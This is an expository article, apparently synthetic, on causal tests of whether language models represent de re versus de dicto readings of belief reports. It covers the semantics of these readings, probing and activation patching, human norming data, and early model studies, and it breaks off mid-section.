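# Causal tests for de re and de dicto readings of belief reports in language models

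## Belief reports, their two readings, and how activations are edited

A belief report is a sentence about what someone believes, such as "Anna believes that the mayor took the money." Reports of wants, hopes and fears work in much the same way, and linguists call them all attitude reports. Many of them have two readings. In the de re reading (Latin for "about the thing"), "the mayor" stands for the person who really is mayor, whether or not Anna thinks of that person as mayor. In the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), the phrase is part of the content of Anna's belief and stands for whoever she takes the mayor to be.

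Language models process such sentences too, and the right answer to a follow-up question often depends on the reading. An experimenter may want to know whether a model has an internal state that records which reading applies and that its later answers depend on. The answers alone cannot settle this, since a model might reach the same answers some other way. The experimenter can, however, edit the numbers inside the model while it runs and check whether the answers change as they would if the reading changed. But a text that forces one reading also differs in wording from a text that forces the other, so a change in the answers may come from the wording rather than the reading. No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have run the full test, though researchers have tried parts of it on related problems.

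### One sentence, two suspects

Suppose that Otto is the mayor, but Anna, who knows both Otto and Karl, wrongly thinks Karl is. Money has vanished from the town hall. A neighbour who knows all this says, "Anna believes that the mayor took the money." On the de re reading, Anna suspects Otto, and the neighbour calls him "the mayor" though Anna doesn't know that he is. On the de dicto reading, Anna suspects Karl and would herself say, "The mayor took the money."

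Linguists make the difference exact with possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. In lecture notes for a semantics course at MIT, von Fintel and Heim set out a standard account of "believe", which goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka. On this account, Anna's belief worlds are all the worlds compatible with everything she believes, and she believes something if it is true in every one of them. If it is false in even one, she considers it possibly false and so does not believe it. Anna has no view on how many banknotes the safe held, so the number differs among her belief worlds. She believes that Karl is mayor, so he is mayor in all of them. The actual mayor is Otto, so the actual world is not one of her belief worlds.

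The two readings then look like this:

De dicto: ∀w′ ∈ B(Anna, w): took(mayor(w′), w′)

De re: ∀w′ ∈ B(Anna, w): took(mayor(w), w′)

Here w is the actual world, and B(Anna, w) is the set of worlds compatible with what Anna believes in w. ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in", so each line begins "for every world w′ in Anna's set of belief worlds". The expression mayor(w) stands for the one person who is mayor in w, and mayor(w′) for the one person who is mayor in w′. The expression took(x, w′) means that x took the money in w′.

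The formulas differ only by a prime mark on the world in which one looks up the mayor. The mayor is Karl in every belief world w′, so the de dicto formula means "in all of Anna's belief worlds, Karl took the money." The expression mayor(w) refers to Otto whichever belief world we consider, so the de re formula means "in all of Anna's belief worlds, Otto took the money." On both readings the taking happens in the belief worlds, so the report can be true even if nobody actually took anything.

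The item's two readings differ because Anna is mistaken and because the item uses a description, "the mayor". If she knew that Otto was mayor, mayor(w) and mayor(w′) would be the same man throughout, and the readings would coincide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* explains that an ordinary description like "the mayor" can pick out different individuals in different worlds, whereas a name, on the philosopher Saul Kripke's view, picks out the same individual in all of them. If the item used "Otto" instead of "the mayor", the choice of world would make no difference.

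An older account draws the distinction by scope, meaning which part of the sentence governs which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* traces this account to Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions. The de re reading moves the description out of the belief clause, as in "The mayor is such that Anna believes that he took the money." Because a town has exactly one mayor, this version and the formula with mayor(w) are true in the same situations, so the choice between them does not affect the Otto item. With phrases like "a mayor" or "every mayor", the two accounts can give different truth conditions, and semanticists then discuss readings beyond de re and de dicto.

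Reports of other attitudes, such as wanting and hoping, have the same two readings. In an example from Grano's *The de dicto/de re Ambiguity* (2021), someone who wants to marry a plumber may have a particular plumber in mind or may only want a spouse with that trade. *Intensionalizing Abstract Meaning Representations* (Williamson, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) gives logical forms for both readings of "The boy hopes to buy a violin" as part of a scheme for representing sentence meaning in computers. In the de re form, the noun "violin" takes the actual world as its argument, so there is a real violin that the boy hopes to buy. In the de dicto form, he hopes to own a violin and need not care which one.

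### Quine's spy and referential opacity

The modern debate starts with Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), which calls the two readings "relational" and "notional". Later writers call them de re and de dicto. Someone who wants a sloop may want a particular sloop (relational) or "mere relief from slooplessness" (notional). Belief reports have the same two readings. Most people believe that there are spies, but there is nobody in particular whom they believe to be one.

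Quine then gave an example that is still discussed in the literature. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and suspects that he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing once, at the beach, and believes is not a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Ralph seems to believe that Ortcutt is a spy under the description "the man in the brown hat", but not under the description "the man seen at the beach".

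Quine called contexts like these referentially opaque, because swapping one expression for another that refers to the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the stock example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, yet it sounds wrong to conclude that she believes Clark Kent can fly. The parallel argument about Anna is that Otto is the mayor and Anna believes that the mayor took the money, so Anna believes that Otto took the money. This conclusion follows on the de re reading, but on the de dicto reading it does not follow and is false in the story as told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives openness to this kind of swap as one definition of de re. This is useful for experiments because the two readings differ in which follow-up statements a careful reader should accept.

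Quine's remedy was to add a second belief relation, which holds between Ralph, a man and an attribute rather than between Ralph and a whole proposition. In this second sense, Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt, whatever one calls Ortcutt. But then Ralph also believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt. Quine accepted this but denied that Ralph contradicts himself, since Ralph does not believe of anyone that he both is and is not a spy.

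Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, found that Quine's rule for passing from the ordinary relation to the new one was too permissive. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He will conclude that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is a shortest spy, the rule implies that Ralph believes that person to be a spy, even though Ralph has never met or heard of him and could not help the FBI identify him. Kaplan therefore required that Ralph think of the person under a name or description that denotes him, derives from him through some causal chain (such as a sighting or a story passed on by others), and is vivid enough for Ralph to have him in mind.

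Philosophers still dispute whether conditions like Kaplan's are the right ones, but his case suggests that a test story should include some contact between Anna and Otto, because the de re reading has little support if she has never come across him. The Ortcutt case also shows a limit of the formulas above. Ralph's belief worlds contain two men where the actual world has one, and the simple de re formula does not determine which of the two counts as Ortcutt. Grano discusses this problem under the label "double vision". The Otto item avoids it because Otto and Karl are two men, as Anna believes.

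### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and updates it in a series of steps called layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs, as opposed to its weights, which training has already fixed.

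Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the resulting picture as a set of parallel streams, one "residual stream" for each token. A layer does not replace the vector in a stream. It computes something from it and adds the result back in. In symbols, with i for the token's position and l for the layer:

x(i, l+1) = x(i, l) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the vector at token i as it enters layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and m(i, l) comes from a small network that works on token i alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

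In the left-to-right models that generate text, attention at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Two texts that are identical up to and including a certain token therefore produce identical activations at that token, whatever comes later. In the Otto item, if the sentence that settles the reading comes after the report, the activations at "mayor" cannot reflect it. The experimenter has to either put that sentence before the report or look at a later token, such as the last token of a question about whom Anna suspects.

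A single stream can also carry several pieces of information at once. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens. As Millière and Buckner explain, each head works with a small subspace of the stream, meaning a few of the thousands of directions in the vector. Subspaces for different heads need not overlap, which makes the stream something like a memory with separate addresses. The same vector at the same token could hold the fact that Otto is mayor, the fact that Anna thinks otherwise and the reading of the report (if the model records it), so swapping the whole vector would swap all three.

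### Probing, patching and steering

Probing is the oldest and easiest way to look for such information. The experimenter runs the model on many texts that force either the de re or the de dicto reading, saves the activations at a chosen token and layer, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the reading.

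A probe that can decode the reading from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Later layers may not use the information the probe detects. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the reading. If every de re text and no de dicto text contained the phrase "without realising it", a probe for that phrase would score perfectly. Millière and Buckner take a stricter standard from the philosophical literature. An activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing provides evidence only about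 the first condition.

Showing that a model uses information encoded in its activations requires an intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, trained linear probes on BERT, a model that fills in masked words, to predict whether a word lies inside a relative clause. They then moved the activation at a masked verb across the probes' decision boundary, so that it wrongly encoded the verb as inside or outside the clause, while changing as little else as possible. They measured how often the model then got the verb's grammatical number wrong. If errors rise when the activation is moved in one direction and fall when it is moved in the other, this suggests that the model relies on clause boundaries for agreement. The same reasoning applies to de re and de dicto readings, although they are harder to target than clause boundaries.

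Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" (the donor) and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" (the recipient), where the answer is "Berlin". The experimenter then runs the Germany prompt again, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the patched component carries information that the model uses to produce the answer. For the Otto item, the donor would be a text that forces the de re reading, and the recipient would be one that forces the de dicto reading. The experimenter would test whether patching changes the model's answer about whom Anna suspects from Karl to Otto.

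Steering adds a chosen vector v to an activation. The experimenter replaces x(i, l) with x(i, l) + αv, where the number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Experimenters often compute v by averaging the activations over many texts of one kind and subtracting the average over texts of another kind, for example de re minus de dicto. They can then apply v to any text without a matching donor. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so a changed answer is weak evidence unless it is the change that the hypothesis predicts. Even if the answer switches cleanly from Karl to Otto, the vector might only be making the name "Otto" more likely in any text.

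## What a reading variable is and what can be mistaken for it

An edit to a model's activations tests a hypothesis only if the experimenter can say beforehand which answers should change and which should not. The hypothesis here is that the model has a reading variable, R, set to either de re or de dicto, and that its later answers depend on R.

### The hypothesis as a causal model

A causal model states which variables depend directly on which others. For the Otto story it can be as small as this:

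R = f(context, report)

answer = g(question, R, facts)

The facts are whatever the story establishes, such as who is really mayor. For the question "Whom does Anna suspect?", g gives the real mayor if R is de re, and the man Anna takes to be mayor if R is de dicto. Once R and the facts are fixed, the wording of the context should not affect the answer. A language model that produced the name "Otto" directly from some phrase in the context would break this rule, even if it answered every question correctly.

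A state has to meet three conditions to count as R. First, it must change when the reading changes and the words stay nearly the same. The words can't be exactly the same, because identical texts produce identical activations, but an experimenter can use the same words in a different order. For example, putting the sentence "The neighbour will use the neighbour's description of the suspect, not Anna's" before the report forces the de re reading. Swapping "the neighbour's" and "Anna's" in that sentence forces the de dicto reading.

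R must also stay the same when the wording changes but the reading doesn't. "Anna has no idea that the man she suspects holds any office" also forces the de re reading, but shares few words with the sentence about descriptions. Finally, R must affect more than one inference, because a state that affects only the answer to "Whom does Anna suspect?" may be a stored answer.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as setting R. The causal model predicts what happens when R is set to de re, but the experimenter can only overwrite activations at some token and layer. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this can go wrong with a dialogue between two invented researchers. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes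 too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt because its result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people interpret actions this way, every causal model that fits the data from before any intervention also passes every experimental test. Someone who tries many subspaces and gives the name "R" to whichever one produced the expected answers is reasoning much as Sofia does. It is safer to choose the token, layer and subspace using one set of stories, then test the predictions on stories and questions that were not used to make that choice.

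### Inferences that depend on the reading

The table lists questions whose answers differ between the readings. The last two rows replace "the mayor" with an indefinite phrase, "a spy".

| Question | De re | De dicto |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does Anna suspect? | Otto | Karl |
| Otto is Petra's uncle. Does it follow that Anna believes Petra's uncle took the money? | Yes | No |
| Would Anna herself say, "The mayor took the money"? | No | Yes |
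| "Anna believes that a spy took the money." Does it follow that there is a spy? | Yes | No |
| Can the neighbour go on, "He lives in Mill Lane"? | Yes | Not if Anna suspects nobody in particular |

The answer "no" to the question about Anna's own words depends on her mistake about who is mayor. A de re report alone would not settle the answer. *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, by Zhang and Davidson, gives the example "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition". On the de re reading, Julie may or may not know that the poem is Elizabeth's.

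A forcing context can reveal one of these answers. The sentence about whose description the neighbour will use practically settles whether Anna would use it, so the row about her own words tests nothing in that context. A context in which Anna watches Otto empty the safe is worse, because the model can name her suspect without reading the report. A simple check is to delete the report and see whether the model still gives the same answers. If it does, they don't depend on how it interpreted the report.

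The rows about substitution and existence do not always match, either. Fodor (1970), in *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, gives the example "He recognised his long lost daughter." On either reading, there is someone he recognised. Suppose the daughter is also his usual waitress. If the sentence means only that he found her face familiar, it follows that he recognised his usual waitress. If it means that he realised she was his daughter, this does not follow. So the existence test gives the same result on both readings while the substitution test gives different ones, although Quine had treated the two tests as inseparable.

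### Other states that could produce the same answers

Choosing the texts well rules out some rival explanations. Comparing "Anna believes that the mayor took the money" with "The mayor took the money" would not separate the effect of the reading from that of the verb "believes". In the Otto story the report is the same under both readings, so the verb cannot explain a difference. A general bias towards "yes" is also easy to detect, because moving from de dicto to de re should change the substitution answer from no to yes and the answer about Anna's own words from yes to no. A push towards "yes" would make the second answer wrong.

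The identity of the referent is harder to distinguish from R. An activation copied from a de re run of the Otto story might carry R, or it might carry only the referent, Otto. Copying it into a different story can separate these possibilities. Suppose Lena is mayor of another town, Bruno thinks Jonas is, and the context forces the de dicto reading of "Bruno believes that the mayor took the money." Without any edit, the model should answer that Bruno suspects Jonas. If the copied activation carries only R, the answer should change to Lena, because the reading is now de re and Lena is still the mayor. If it carries the referent, the answer should move towards Otto, who isn't in the story.

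The most troublesome alternative to R is a switch between belief and reality. Interpretability researchers call such a switch a router when it selects which of the two a model reads out. The questions "Who is mayor?" and "Who does Anna think is mayor?" also have the answers Otto and Karl, so flipping the switch could change Anna's suspect from Karl to Otto, just as changing R would. But R affects only where the model looks up the mayor, and the theft remains something Anna believes on either reading. After a successful edit of R, the model should still answer "Karl" when asked who Anna thinks is mayor, and it should still treat who really took the money as an open question. If it now says that Otto really took it, the edit has moved the whole report out of Anna's beliefs.

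The remaining candidate is specificity, which is whether the report is about a particular individual. In the Otto story, both readings have Anna suspecting a man she knows, so specificity stays constant. With "a spy", it usually changes along with the reading, as in Quine's examples of the sloop and the spies. An edit that changes the answers about the spy could therefore be changing specificity. Whether specificity is an alternative to R or part of it depends on how many readings there are.

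### The third reading and the disputed fourth

Fodor argued that whether a report of this kind is about a particular thing is independent of whose description it uses. Her example was "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's," but later papers have mostly discussed a variant, "Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's." Suppose Adrian has decided what kind of jacket he wants but has no particular jacket in mind, and he doesn't know that Malte owns one of that kind. The report seems true, but it is neither de re, because there is no particular jacket Adrian wants, nor de dicto, because he doesn't want the jacket to be like Malte's as such. Linguists call this the third reading, or the non-specific transparent reading. "Transparent" means that the description fits in reality, whatever Adrian thinks, and "opaque" means that it is part of the content of his desire.

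Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations:

| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | De re: Adrian has chosen one jacket and doesn't know it is like Malte's | Fourth reading: Adrian has chosen one jacket and wants it as a jacket like Malte's |
| Non-specific | Third reading: Adrian has chosen a kind of jacket and doesn't know Malte has one | De dicto: any jacket will do, provided it is like Malte's |

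Benbaji-Elhadad, in *Reconstruction, bare quantification, and the fourth reading*, gives a formula for each combination, using a similar sentence about an inexpensive coat. For the jacket, let D be the set of worlds in which Adrian gets what he wants. J(x, w) means that x is a jacket like Malte's in w, buys(x, w′) means that Adrian buys x in w′, and ∃x means "there is an x such that":

De re: ∃x: J(x, w) and ∀w′ ∈ D: buys(x, w′)

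Third: ∀w′ ∈ D: ∃x: J(x, w) and buys(x, w′)

De dicto: ∀w′ ∈ D: ∃x: J(x, w′) and buys(x, w′)

Fourth: ∃x: ∀w′ ∈ D: J(x, w′) and buys(x, w′)

Adrian buys the same jacket in every world in D if ∃x comes first, but the jacket can differ from world to world if ∀w′ comes first. The prime mark inside J distinguishes the opaque reading from the transparent one, as it distinguished de dicto from de re in the formulas for Anna.

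Semanticists generally accept the third reading, but most reject the fourth. Their main argument is that "Mary wants to buy an inexpensive coat. But it is actually quite expensive" sounds contradictory when "it" refers back to the coat. The fourth reading should make this consistent, since the coat would only have to be inexpensive in Mary's mind. Szabó replies in *Specific, Yet Opaque* that "Mary thinks she bought an inexpensive coat. It is actually quite expensive" is consistent, and that this is hard to explain without the fourth reading.

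Szabó's best case for the fourth reading is a belief report. The police show Alex photographs of his neighbours. He identifies 17 of them as terrorists and says of 11 of those that they live across the street, but he never counts them. An officer who kept a tally reports, "Alex believes that eleven terrorists live across the street from him." This seems true, even if none of the neighbours is a terrorist and Alex has no opinion about the number. The report takes the description "terrorists" from Alex and the number from the officer's tally. Benbaji-Elhadad uses the grammar of the relative clause to explain away a parallel example with "could", but does not explain examples like Alex's. The fourth reading is therefore a poor basis for a test with agreed right answers, though belief reports may still have it.

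Definite descriptions such as "the mayor" raise a similar question. If Charley thinks that whoever broke into his house last night has been arrested, and the speaker knows that the burglar also stole Charley's car, can the speaker report that Charley thinks the man who stole his car has been arrested? Fodor held that the speaker can, but expected some scepticism. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by making sure that Anna has a particular man in mind on both readings, as the Otto story does. But such stories vary only whether the description is Anna's or the speaker's, so they cannot show whether the model records specificity separately.

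A description in an attitude report can have more than two readings. Fodor finds three for "Jim's best friend" in "Charley hopes that Mary thinks that Jim's best friend is a busdriver." The description may be the speaker's alone, it may also be part of how Charley thinks of the man, or it may be part of how Charley hopes Mary thinks of him as well. A two-valued reading variable R could therefore at best cover reports with a single attitude verb. R would also have to be defined for a particular phrase, since one description in "Anna believes that the mayor bribed the treasurer" can be de re and the other de dicto.

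### Reports that may have no fixed reading

Pross, in *Fodor's puzzle and the semantics of attitude reports*, criticizes the division into readings more radically, arguing that the third reading itself splits into at least three. Take the report that Adrian wants a jacket like Malte's. In one case, a shop stocks several jackets that happen to be like Malte's, and Adrian wants one of those. In another, Adrian wants a jacket from a catalogue, unaware that it has the same design as Malte's. That design has sold out, so there are no jackets like Malte's for him to choose from, and the formula for the third reading wrongly makes the report false.

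In Pross's last case, Adrian wants a jacket from the brand with the three stripes, but not from Adidas, because he doesn't know that these are the same brand. Fritz, who doesn't know this either, has seen Malte's three-striped jacket and reports that Adrian wants one like it. No jacket could meet Adrian's description, yet Pross judges the report true. Pross concludes that the more finely a theory distinguishes readings, the more of them it yields. In a talk later that year, *Fodor's puzzle and the metasemantics of attitude reports*, Pross (2014) went further and argued that "readings" are properties of the logical notation a theorist chooses, not of the reports.

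On this view an attitude report is underspecified, meaning that it leaves some matters open, and a hearer can draw useful conclusions without settling them. Someone who hears "Watch out! He's dangerous" can run for cover without knowing who "he" is. Someone who wants to avoid dressing like Adrian can drop the plan to buy a jacket like Malte's without asking whether Adrian has a particular jacket in mind or knows what Malte wears. Pross adds that a hearer who already knew enough to pick out one reading would learn nothing from the report.

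Pross's argument is persuasive for casual conversation, but less so for the Otto story. "Whom does Anna suspect?" has no answer until something settles whether "the mayor" is Anna's description or the neighbour's. The argument does suggest that a model might leave both readings open while it processes the report and choose between them only when a question requires it.

*Non-de dicto construals as a unified phenomenon* (Mayr and Schmitt, 2024) reaches a related conclusion from sentences that count believers. At a party, Joe sees Eve dancing with Ann, whom he doesn't recognise, and concludes that the two are lovers. Bill knows both women and thinks they are a couple for his own reasons. Joe's belief about Ann is de re and Bill's is de dicto. Mayr and Schmitt judge "Two guests think that Eve is involved with Ann" true here, and find "Exactly one guest thinks that Eve is involved with Ann" very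 odd. If "thinks that Eve is involved with Ann" had two separate meanings, each would be true of one guest, and the "exactly one" sentence should be acceptable. They propose a single, weaker meaning that covers both kinds of belief. *Non-de dicto construals as a uniform phenonemon*, also by Mayr and Schmitt, extends the argument to the third reading, with "a student" in place of "Ann".

The weak meaning needs a restriction, and they take it from the question the conversation is trying to answer. If people are discussing whether Eve is single, it is fine to report that Joe thinks she is involved with Ann. If they are discussing who Joe thinks was at the party, "Joe believes that Ann was at the party" sounds wrong, even though Joe saw her there. So in an experiment, the follow-up question could influence the model's reading of the report as well as reveal it.

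### What each view predicts for an edit

These views predict different results when an edit learned from one kind of report is applied to another. Suppose an experimenter learns from stories like Otto's how to change a de dicto report into a de re one, then applies the same edit to the report about Adrian's jacket, in a context that forces the de dicto reading. Before the edit, the model's answers should be that Adrian would describe what he wants as "a jacket like Malte's" and that he has no particular jacket in mind.

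If one shared variable controls both answers, both should change. One answer should now be that Adrian has chosen a particular jacket and wouldn't describe it by reference to Malte. The other should allow substitution, so that if Malte is the team's goalkeeper, Adrian wants a jacket like the goalkeeper's, whether or not he has heard of either.

If the model has two independent variables, one for whose description it is and one for specificity, the edit should produce the third reading. The model's answers about Adrian's own words and about the goalkeeper should change, but it should still answer that Adrian has no particular jacket in mind. A different edit, learned from reports that vary only in specificity, should change only the answer about whether he has a particular jacket in mind. Researchers could also set the variables to the disputed fourth combination. Coherent answers would show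 that the model can represent this combination, but they wouldn't settle whether the English sentence can mean it.

If Pross is right and something similar holds for language models, an edit may change one inference without changing the others. For example, an edit that changes whom Anna suspects might not affect substitution. Editing the activations at the report might also do nothing, because the model computes each answer only at the question. An effect that appears only at the question would not by itself rule out a shared variable, since a model could also compute R there. A better test is whether an edit learned at the end of "Whom does Anna suspect?" also works at the end of "Would Anna call him the mayor?"

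Mayr and Schmitt's party example provides another test, which needs no edit. A model that applies one value of R to the whole sentence should count one guest who thinks that Eve is involved with Ann, whichever value R has, while a model that uses the weaker meaning should count two.

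## How people and language models interpret ambiguous belief reports

All these predictions depend on the model's answers changing with the forcing context. If the model names Karl as Anna's suspect in both contexts, there is no difference in its answers to trace by patching between them.

An experimenter should therefore test the model's behaviour before editing anything. The test needs agreed right answers, which for readings of an English sentence must come from English speakers. But people disagree about de re reports more than the textbook examples suggest.

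### How people judge the two readings

Linguists have mostly relied on their own intuitions about which readings a report allows, and these intuitions conflict. *Do Lawyers Misread the Law?* (Boivin, 2025) contrasts two examples. In the first, John reviews an anonymous abstract and expects the conference to accept it, not knowing that you wrote it. Von Fintel and Heim hold that "John believes that your abstract will be accepted" is true on a de re reading. In the second, Sally hears a man laughing in the street and thinks he is happy, without recognising him as her brother. The philosopher Nelson holds that "Sally believes that her brother is happy" has no de re reading, though the two sentences have the same structure.

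In 2021, Zhang and Davidson gave four stories to 120 native speakers of English. In one, Julie is judging a poetry competition and believes that a certain poem about the ocean will win. She thinks Nicole wrote it, but Elizabeth did. "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition" is true de dicto, and the same sentence with "Elizabeth's poem" is true de re. Each participant rated two de re and two de dicto sentences on a sliding scale from disagreement to agreement. The table shows how many people accepted both, one or neither of the sentences of each kind, alongside figures from Boivin's later repetition of the study with lawyers and non-lawyers.

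| Group | Reading | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 speakers (Zhang and Davidson, 2021) | De dicto | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| | De re | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| 28 non-lawyers (Boivin) | De dicto | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| | De re | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 18 lawyers (Boivin) | De dicto | 67% | 28% | 6% |
| | De re | 44% | 39% | 17% |

All of these sentences are true according to semantic theory, but at most half of any group accepted both de re sentences. Zhang and Davidson later repeated their experiment with a five-point scale and analysed the answers of 51 people. Nobody chose "highly disagree" for a de dicto sentence. About a quarter of the ratings for de re sentences were "highly disagree", though "highly agree" was still the most common choice. Much of the disagreement was therefore outright rejection. There was a large gap between the readings in two stories and no clear gap in two others.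 In one story with no clear gap, people readily accepted "Mrs. Johnson believes that Grace's gift was sent by Mike", although Mrs. Johnson thinks the gift is for her other daughter.

Two further experiments traced the rejections to Julie's mistake. Following the linguist Sudo, Zhang and Davidson distinguish ignorance contexts, in which Julie admires the poem without knowing who wrote it, from misapprehension contexts, in which she credits it to the wrong poet. After the ignorance version, people accepted "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win the competition" about as readily as they did after a de dicto story, in which Julie is a fan of Elizabeth's and expects whatever Elizabeth submitted to win. In the last experiment, 54 people rated de re sentences after both kinds of context. One person chose "highly disagree" both times after ignorance contexts, compared with nine after misapprehension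 contexts.

Zhang and Davidson tentatively explain this as competition between two descriptions of the same poem. The misapprehension story supplies both descriptions, and the opening words "Julie believes that" lead readers to expect the one Julie would use.

This complicates the Otto story, because Anna is also mistaken, not merely ignorant. The parallel isn't exact, though. In Zhang and Davidson's misapprehension stories, one object has two descriptions, and readers judge whether a sentence using one of them is acceptable. The Otto story instead has one description that could refer to either of two men, and readers must say which. Zhang and Davidson's experiments included no item of this kind, so we can't infer from them how many people would answer "Otto" after a de re cue.

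If Anna had no idea who was mayor, the de re reading would probably be easier, but this would spoil the item because the de dicto reading would no longer point to Karl. It would mean that she suspects whoever holds the office, so the two readings would also differ in specificity.

### Lawyers and non-lawyers

Boivin used the four misapprehension stories to test a claim about legal training. The legal scholar Anderson had argued that lawyers tend to overlook de dicto readings of statutes. In one of Anderson's cases, *Whiteley v. Chappell* (1868), a man went to vote under the name of a dead neighbour. The law forbade impersonating "any person entitled to vote", and the court reluctantly accepted the defence that a dead person is not entitled to vote. On a de dicto reading, the court could have convicted him for trying to pass as an entitled voter, whether or not that voter existed.

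Boivin counted anyone with at least two years of legal education as a lawyer. The two groups did not differ significantly on either kind of sentence (p = 0.457 for de re, p = 0.371 for de dicto). The lawyers were slightly less likely to accept both de re sentences, the opposite of what Anderson's claim predicts. But with only 18 lawyers rating two sentences of each kind, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Boivin also notes that a bias might appear only in legal settings.

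Boivin also timed the answers. People took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond to de dicto sentences and 2.8 seconds to respond to de re ones. Boivin reports this difference as statistically significant in the results section (p = 0.0436) but as not significant in the discussion, and only one of the four stories showed it when analysed separately. The timings are weak evidence that the de dicto reading comes more easily.

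### Why test items need human norming

Experimenters cannot rely on semantic theory alone to decide which answers are correct. If a quarter of readers reject a de re sentence that is true according to the theory, a model that rejects it may be interpreting it as those readers do. Marking its answer as an error would then reflect disagreement over the sentence more than a fault in the model.

The remedy is to norm the items by giving them to people first and keeping only those on which they largely agree. For the Otto story, one group would read the de re version and another the de dicto version, and both would answer "Whom does Anna suspect?" The item stays if nearly everyone in the first group says Otto and nearly everyone in the second says Karl. Separate groups are safer because reading one version may affect how people read the next. Zhang and Davidson suspected this in their last experiment,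 where people who had seen misapprehension contexts seemed more inclined to reject de re sentences in ignorance contexts too.

Control questions also need norming. Boivin reused materials from Zhang and Davidson in which the expected answer to "Elizabeth is a young poet" was "definitely true". The story only calls her "younger", and 23 of Boivin's 50 participants answered "uncertain". Boivin then accepted any answer to that question, which brought seven of the eleven excluded participants back into the analysis.

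### Early model tests and the words that gave answers away

Researchers ran several relevant tests of language models between 2022 and 2024. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) studied referential opacity in GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, which were already a few years old. They trained a probe to decide from a model's activations whether two sentences are equivalent when one names something and the other describes it. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that Gagarin was the first.

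The probe sorted every pair correctly for both models. But it could have done so from the verb alone, since pairs with attitude verbs such as "wants" were always non-equivalent. Wu and colleagues then joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every pair now contained both kinds of verb, and the answer depended on which clause changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, compared with 50% for guessing.

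The test provides little evidence about the two readings because its answer key is based entirely on the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, someone who wants to meet Gagarin does want to meet the first person in space. Wu and colleagues expect that people without training on the task would probably call such pairs equivalent.

Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, came closer to testing the contrast directly. They used a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that others had trained to work out what pronouns refer to. They generated 345,600 sentences from templates, 259,200 with verbs such as "believes" and "wants" and 86,400 with verbs of perception such as "sees". Each sentence had three possible follow-ups, such as "I met her", which made 1,036,800 test items.

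"Mary believes that a dentist is singing" has two readings, which affect who "her" can refer to if the next sentence is "I met her." On the de re reading there is a real dentist, so "her" can refer to the dentist or to Mary. On the de dicto reading the dentist may exist only in Mary's beliefs, so "her" should refer to Mary. Kamath and Bradford subtracted the model's score for the dentist from its score for Mary. This difference was 2.58 points higher with attitude verbs than with perception verbs, and 2.89 points higher with "a dentist" than with "that dentist". Both effects were in the predicted direction and highly significant.

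The theory also predicts an interaction between the two words. Changing "sees" to "believes" should matter much less with "that dentist" than with "a dentist", because "that dentist" refers to a real person whatever the verb. RoBERTa didn't show this interaction. The effect of the verb was 0.52 points smaller with "a" than with "that", the opposite of the prediction, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.152).

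Without an interaction, the two effects have a simpler explanation. A model could raise Mary's score once for the word "believes" and again for the word "a", which would produce both effects without distinguishing the readings. The de dicto reading needs both an attitude verb and a suitable noun phrase, so a model that tracks the reading should respond to the combination. Kamath and Bradford also caution that they tested only one model on a narrow range of sentences.

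### A preference for de dicto

*Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) tested models on contexts that rule out one reading, although its sentences contain dates instead of attitude verbs. "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German" can be about the man who was pope in 2010 (de dicto) or about the present pope as he was in 2010 (de re). In a typical item, the prompt states that Lars Lervik served in a battalion in 2010 and in a brigade in 2019, and that military units do not change size. The model must then interpret the claim, dated June 2019, that Lervik's unit was a brigade in March 2010. The claim can only be about his 2019 unit, so the reading is de re. Replacing "brigade" with "battalion" makes it de dicto.

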